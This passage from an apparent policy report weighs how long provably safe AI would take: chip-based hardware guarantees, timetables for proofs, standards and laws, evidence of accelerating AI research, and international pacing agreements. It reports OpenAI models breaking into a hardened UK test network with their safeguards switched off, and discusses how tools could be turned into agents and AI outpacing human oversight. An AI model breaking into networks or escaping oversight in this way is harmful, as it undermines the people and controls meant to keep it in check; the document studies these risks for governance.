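Requiring all seven governments to sign each renewal would let any one of them shut down the chips by refusing, while accepting a single signature would let any one of them keep a dangerous system running. Under majority rule, no government could do either alone, but four acting together could still shut down chips in the other three. A baseline ruleset would limit the harm, provided the governments agreed on it before anyone had a reason to abuse the renewal process.

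Chips could also report without enforcing anything. Petrie and colleagues say this would give governments no new coercive power, and that governments frightened by AI would impose some form of oversight anyway. This defence is reasonable for chips that only report, but weaker for chips that enforce rules, because a government that can disable computers remotely no longer needs to send inspectors or persuade a court.

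Reporting threatens privacy, since the guarantee processor can inspect everything its owner does. In principle, it could reveal very little. For example, a chip could confirm that it was in a permitted country without revealing where it was. In Dalrymple's original vision, chips would enforce the rules without sending any information to the authorities, who would not even need to know who owned them. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least for the first versions. Chips can't check all the relevant rules by themselves, and nobody could justify trusting untried hardware without inspections. Inspectors would need a register of owners and locations, so any realistic version would involve some loss of privacy.

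### Rival chipmakers

A rule that covered only a few American companies would have a large effect. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. China's own chips are behind American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

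But buyers who dislike the restrictions would have a reason to switch to Huawei or another rival, and the extra demand would help that rival improve. The June version of the chip security bill would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions. A waiver would protect American sales but leave even more chips outside the rule.

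Over the longer term, an international agreement would be more effective, although any country able to make advanced chips could leave it by making chips without the restriction. In a model by Petrie and colleagues, countries would stay in the agreement if a country that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated AI development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

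If the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, then breaking the agreement with a 75% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. If monitoring of chip factories exposed cheating sooner and cut the chance of winning to 60%, breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.81. But a government that considered the risk of catastrophe negligible, or valued victory much more highly, would still have a reason to leave.

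### The time needed to design the chips

Petrie and colleagues expect very secure enclosures and methods for verifying complex work to take several years to develop, and they want research to begin well before governments need the results. Adapting existing equipment would be faster. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider retrofits and changes to firmware, the basic software built into a device, as well as new chips. In an early version, the card that connects a server to the network could act as the guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras protecting the server.

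Such a system would be much easier for a government to break into, but it could bring some older chips under the rule. The stock of ordinary chips would keep growing during any wait for a better design. If it grows 3.3-fold each year, a three-year wait would leave about 36 times as much non-compliant computing power in the world as there is today.

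## Could the research and the phase-out be finished in time?

To replace unverified AI systems with certified ones, researchers must produce the proofs, standards bodies must decide which proofs count, legislators must require them and owners must switch over. Judging by the cases described earlier, these four stages would take between 10 and 28 years if done one after another, or between five and a half and 16 years with as much overlap as seems realistic. By some extrapolations, AI will be doing nearly all the research at a leading AI company within about a year.

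### Three timetables

The timetables below start at the beginning of 2027 and use durations rounded to the nearest half-year. They assume that someone pays for the work and that no stage fails. Each timetable adds up durations based on a single example and is not a forecast.

The example for the most modest level of provable safety is the rule suggested earlier, that no program in a test environment may connect to an address outside an approved list. One year is enough for the research if ARIA's programme produces convincing results on important systems by late 2027, as planned. The estimate for standards is three and a half years, which is how long Europe's standards bodies will have taken over the main AI Act standards if they meet their current target. The estimate for legislation is the same, because the Act took about that long from proposal to entry into force. Owners then have two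 years to switch, the period the Act allows for general-purpose models already on the market.

The example of verified actions in a bounded domain is a controller for power grids. ARIA's original plan allowed about four years for the research. The aviation software standard took eight years from the start of work to official recognition. The closest precedent for switching to verified systems is automatic braking on US railways, which took 12 years and also had to go into safety-critical equipment belonging to many companies. Adding these times probably counts some work twice, because the railways spent part of the 12 years developing the system.

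The ten-year research figure for a verified general AI is little better than a guess. One reader of Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 post gave a range for the minimum time, with ten years at the top, and Dalrymple used ten years as an illustration. The estimate includes eight years for the standard, as before, and three years for the switch, assuming the law works through AI chips. At recent growth rates, chips made before such a law would provide less than 3% of the world's AI computing after three years.

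In the overlapping version, research, standards and legislation all begin at the same time. Owners start to switch once the law has passed and the research has succeeded, even if the standard is still a draft, but they can't finish switching until the standard is final.

| Years needed | Software around an AI | Power-grid controller | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Standards | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
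| Legislation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Switching over | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Total in sequence | 10 (end of 2036) | 27.5 (mid-2054) | 24.5 (mid-2051) |
| Total with overlap | 5.5 (mid-2032) | 16 (end of 2042) | 13 (end of 2039) |

Standards and legislation take seven of the ten years in the modest timetable. For the grid, replacing equipment takes 12 of the 16 overlapping years. Research takes up most of the time only for general AI, at ten of the 13 years.

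The timeline for general AI appears shorter than the grid controller's only because companies replace chips faster than infrastructure, and because the research estimate is so uncertain. If the research took 30 years, as Dalrymple supposed decision-makers currently expect, the overlapping total would be 33 years. The three-year switch also leaves out open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, which no deadline would remove.

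The US government has given its most important civilian systems five and a half years to replace their cryptography. If grid operators switched that quickly, the overlapping total would drop from 16 years to nine and a half.

The modest rule could take effect much sooner if the six companies in the White House accord adopted it without a law. If the research took one year and the switch then took seven months, they would finish in the summer of 2028. Seven months is the longest that Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for their own change of cryptography. A voluntary rule would cover only those six companies, and any of them could drop the rule later.

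Withdrawing an AI service is faster still. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, according to Fortune (2026). A government willing to leave customers without a replacement could therefore skip most of the last stage for systems that run in a company's own data centres.

### How fast AI is moving

The most detailed public evidence on the pace of AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. A small team spent 11 weeks on the study, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

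The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

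A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out roughly as follows. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.)

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
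2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the work multiplied by the computing power. With the same computing power, researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work.
3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes a still larger boost, perhaps tenfold.

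Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. If the boost keeps growing as the models improve, the process could end soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd relies on one company's data, and the trend could flatten. But every timetable above, even the voluntary one, finishes after his date.

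Computer security offers a more concrete measure. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, follows many of the best practices in cyber defence and has no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run.

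The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models beat it on their first attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The conditions favoured the attackers, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

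The April result came about seven months before the November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. A standards body that spent three and a half years on one standard would take six times as long, so a standard that listed known attacks would be out of date long before it was published. A proof should last longer, because it covers every attack that its model of the system allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. Attackers could still get in through a part of the network that the proof left out.

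### What faster AI would leave unchanged

If AI made research on provable safety ten times as fast, the overlapping total for the modest rule would still be five and a half years, because legislators would need three and a half of those years regardless. The total for the grid would fall from 16 years to 15 and a half. Only the total for general AI would fall much, from 13 years to eight, and the standard would then be the bottleneck.

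A research speedup of less than tenfold would have the same effect. In Cotra's simple model, a tenfold boost to researchers' work speeds up discovery by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. That would cut the ten years of research on general AI to just over three. Legislation takes longer than that, so the totals would be the same.

Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar calculation about AI companies. If programmers spend half their time on work that AI can't speed up, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even free and instant coding can at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and a company can often get around a bottleneck by reorganising the work. Governments have less freedom to do that, since the slow parts of lawmaking often exist to give other people a say.

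AI can draft a bill in minutes and summarise thousands of comments on it overnight. But affected companies need time to object, legislators have to agree, and courts may have to settle what the law means. Standards bodies also need their members' consent. These processes could become faster if governments were frightened enough. The slowest part of replacing equipment is physical work, such as building factories and shutting down a power station long enough to install a new controller. AI could shorten this work only by speeding up construction and manufacturing.

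AI would also speed up some parts of the research more than others. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose correctness is hard to check may not have sped up as much as programming and mathematics. AI can check a proof immediately with a proof checker, but it may take years of operating a power grid to find out whether a model of it left something out.

### What to do if time is short

Tegmark would avoid the deadline by not building superintelligence that nobody can control. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argued that controllable tools could provide much of what people want from AI, including cures for cancer. Neural networks would write the code for these tools, and the code would be verified. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out how to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark said, people would ask him to write the method as a program and then verify the program,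 rather than put him on board to steer.

This fits the timetables well, since each tool can be used once its own proof is ready, without waiting for a verified general AI. Keeping the uncontrollable systems out of use is harder. A law proposed at the start of 2027 would take effect around the middle of 2030, two and a half years after the date in Todd's extrapolation. Until then, Tegmark's plan would depend on every leading company holding back voluntarily.

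Hatfield-Dodds also considers a world of tools unstable, because someone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeating this in a loop. This is a strong objection to a tool that answers any question, but a weaker one to verified rocket software, which can only fly rockets. However, the network that wrote the software would still exist, and anyone with access to it could build the loop.

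Hatfield-Dodds would instead extend present methods, using tests, experiments and analysis of particular threats, along with proofs wherever they work. Companies can start without waiting for a law or a scientific breakthrough, which is a large advantage when every legal timetable runs into the 2030s. But he too wants a high degree of assurance before anyone deploys AI that could cause a catastrophe, and present methods may never provide it. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter of 29 November in which the AI Security Institute's leaders told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Zero Energy revealed a dangerous ability, but the best model breaks into the test network every time, which leaves the institute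 little room to measure the next model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject both proof and present methods as ways to make superintelligence safe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A page on the book's website, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, answers no. It says such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works, and gives the example of Rowhammer, the attack on memory chips mentioned earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept justified risks, but they want AI companies to stop because they think disaster is the likely result. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody would be arguing about the seatbelts.

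*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* estimates that a hundred years would probably be enough with unlimited retries, but that even 300 years might not be if the first real test had to succeed. Astronomers believed for more than a thousand years that the Sun went around the Earth, and gave up the idea only after Galileo's telescope showed moons going around Jupiter. The decisive evidence against a mistaken theory of superintelligence would be a disaster that left nobody to correct the theory.

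If they are right, the research row for general AI can't be given a number of years, and the third timetable never finishes. The argument doesn't apply to the modest level, where engineers can retry as often as they like. ARIA's red teams, for example, are paid to break each verified component so that the builders can repair it. Stopping wouldn't be quick either. A ban on superintelligence would need no research on proofs and no certified replacement, but every country able to build superintelligence would have to pass legislation.

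Omohundro expects governments to act only after AI has caused disasters, and wants designs ready for that moment. The history of phase-outs gives him some support. The US passed a law on automatic braking within five weeks of a train crash. If a law about AI came as quickly, and the proofs and standard for the modest rule were already finished, owners could complete the switch about two years after the disaster. Without that preparation, writing the standard alone would take three and a half years. For the grid controller, preparation would save about four years, but replacing the equipment would still take 12 years. The plan would not help if the first disaster were too large to recover from, the case that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

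### How much slower would AI have to go?

The other way to meet the deadline is to postpone it by slowing AI development. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which says that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that they asked for the means to slow down later but did not call for a change of pace now.

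A rough calculation shows how much AI development would have to slow to fit the timetables. It assumes that AI is one year away from doing nearly all the research at a leading company, as in Todd's extrapolation, and that people want certified systems in place before then.

| Timetable | Years needed | Average pace of AI progress, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Modest rule, adopted voluntarily by six companies | 1.6 | 63% |
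| Modest rule, required by law | 5.5 | 18% |
| General AI | 13 | 8% |
| Power-grid controller | 16 | 6% |

Halving the pace would roughly undo the acceleration that METR found and turn one year into two. That is enough time for the voluntary rule but for none of the others. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The modest law needs four and a half extra years, which would take at least 18 such waits.

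The grid controller may not have to meet this deadline, because verified control of a grid, unlike a proof for general AI, would be useful whenever it arrived. Having that proof before AI can improve itself without human help would require progress to stop almost completely for more than a decade. Anyone who insists on having it by then is in practice asking for something close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

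The signatories' tools for pacing would also take time to develop, and some are the same chips and inspections that would enforce certificates. The world currently "lacks" such tools, according to the letter as quoted in Fortune. If they depend on secure chip enclosures, they are several years away. Simpler measures, such as reporting large training runs and letting inspectors into data centres, could begin much earlier.

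### Could an international agreement close the gap?

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories want an international effort because no single company or country can slow progress alone. A company that slows down loses customers and investors to rivals that don't, even if they would all prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading laboratories as being in this position.

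Countries have sometimes agreed quickly. They adopted the Montreal Protocol about two years after scientists reported the damage to the ozone layer, and they sped up the tanker phase-out a year after the Prestige sank. Both agreements restricted products that port or customs officials could identify, and substitutes already existed or soon would.

Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker an agreement on AI. Burnham floated the plan in September 2026, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). By the end of November he was more urgent, saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

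The government calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
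- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these requires a proof. Nobody yet knows how to state the first mathematically for a general AI. The third would fit proof certificates best, because an expert in any country could run the same checker and get the same answer without trusting the developer or its government. That would be especially useful between the United States and China, although they would still have to agree on the specification.

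The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If the standards included one exact rule, such as the one about test environments, work on it could start without waiting for a law. A shared standard would also spare developers from proving slightly different things in each country.

However, Britain's plan to negotiate before legislating may cause a delay. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common safeguards abroad before it introduces its own AI law. If the talks took all of 2027 and legislation began only afterwards, the modest rule would arrive in the middle of 2033 instead of 2032. Parliament could avoid that delay by working on a bill during the talks and amending it to match whatever the G20 agreed.

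The larger obstacle is who would join. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI, 2026), describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule. A coalition without the United States and China would include few developers of the most advanced models and few makers of the chips those models run on. Its members could still refuse to buy uncertified systems, as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade in CFCs with outsiders. But they would be giving up the best AI available, whereas the countries that stopped buying CFCs soon had substitutes that worked about as well.
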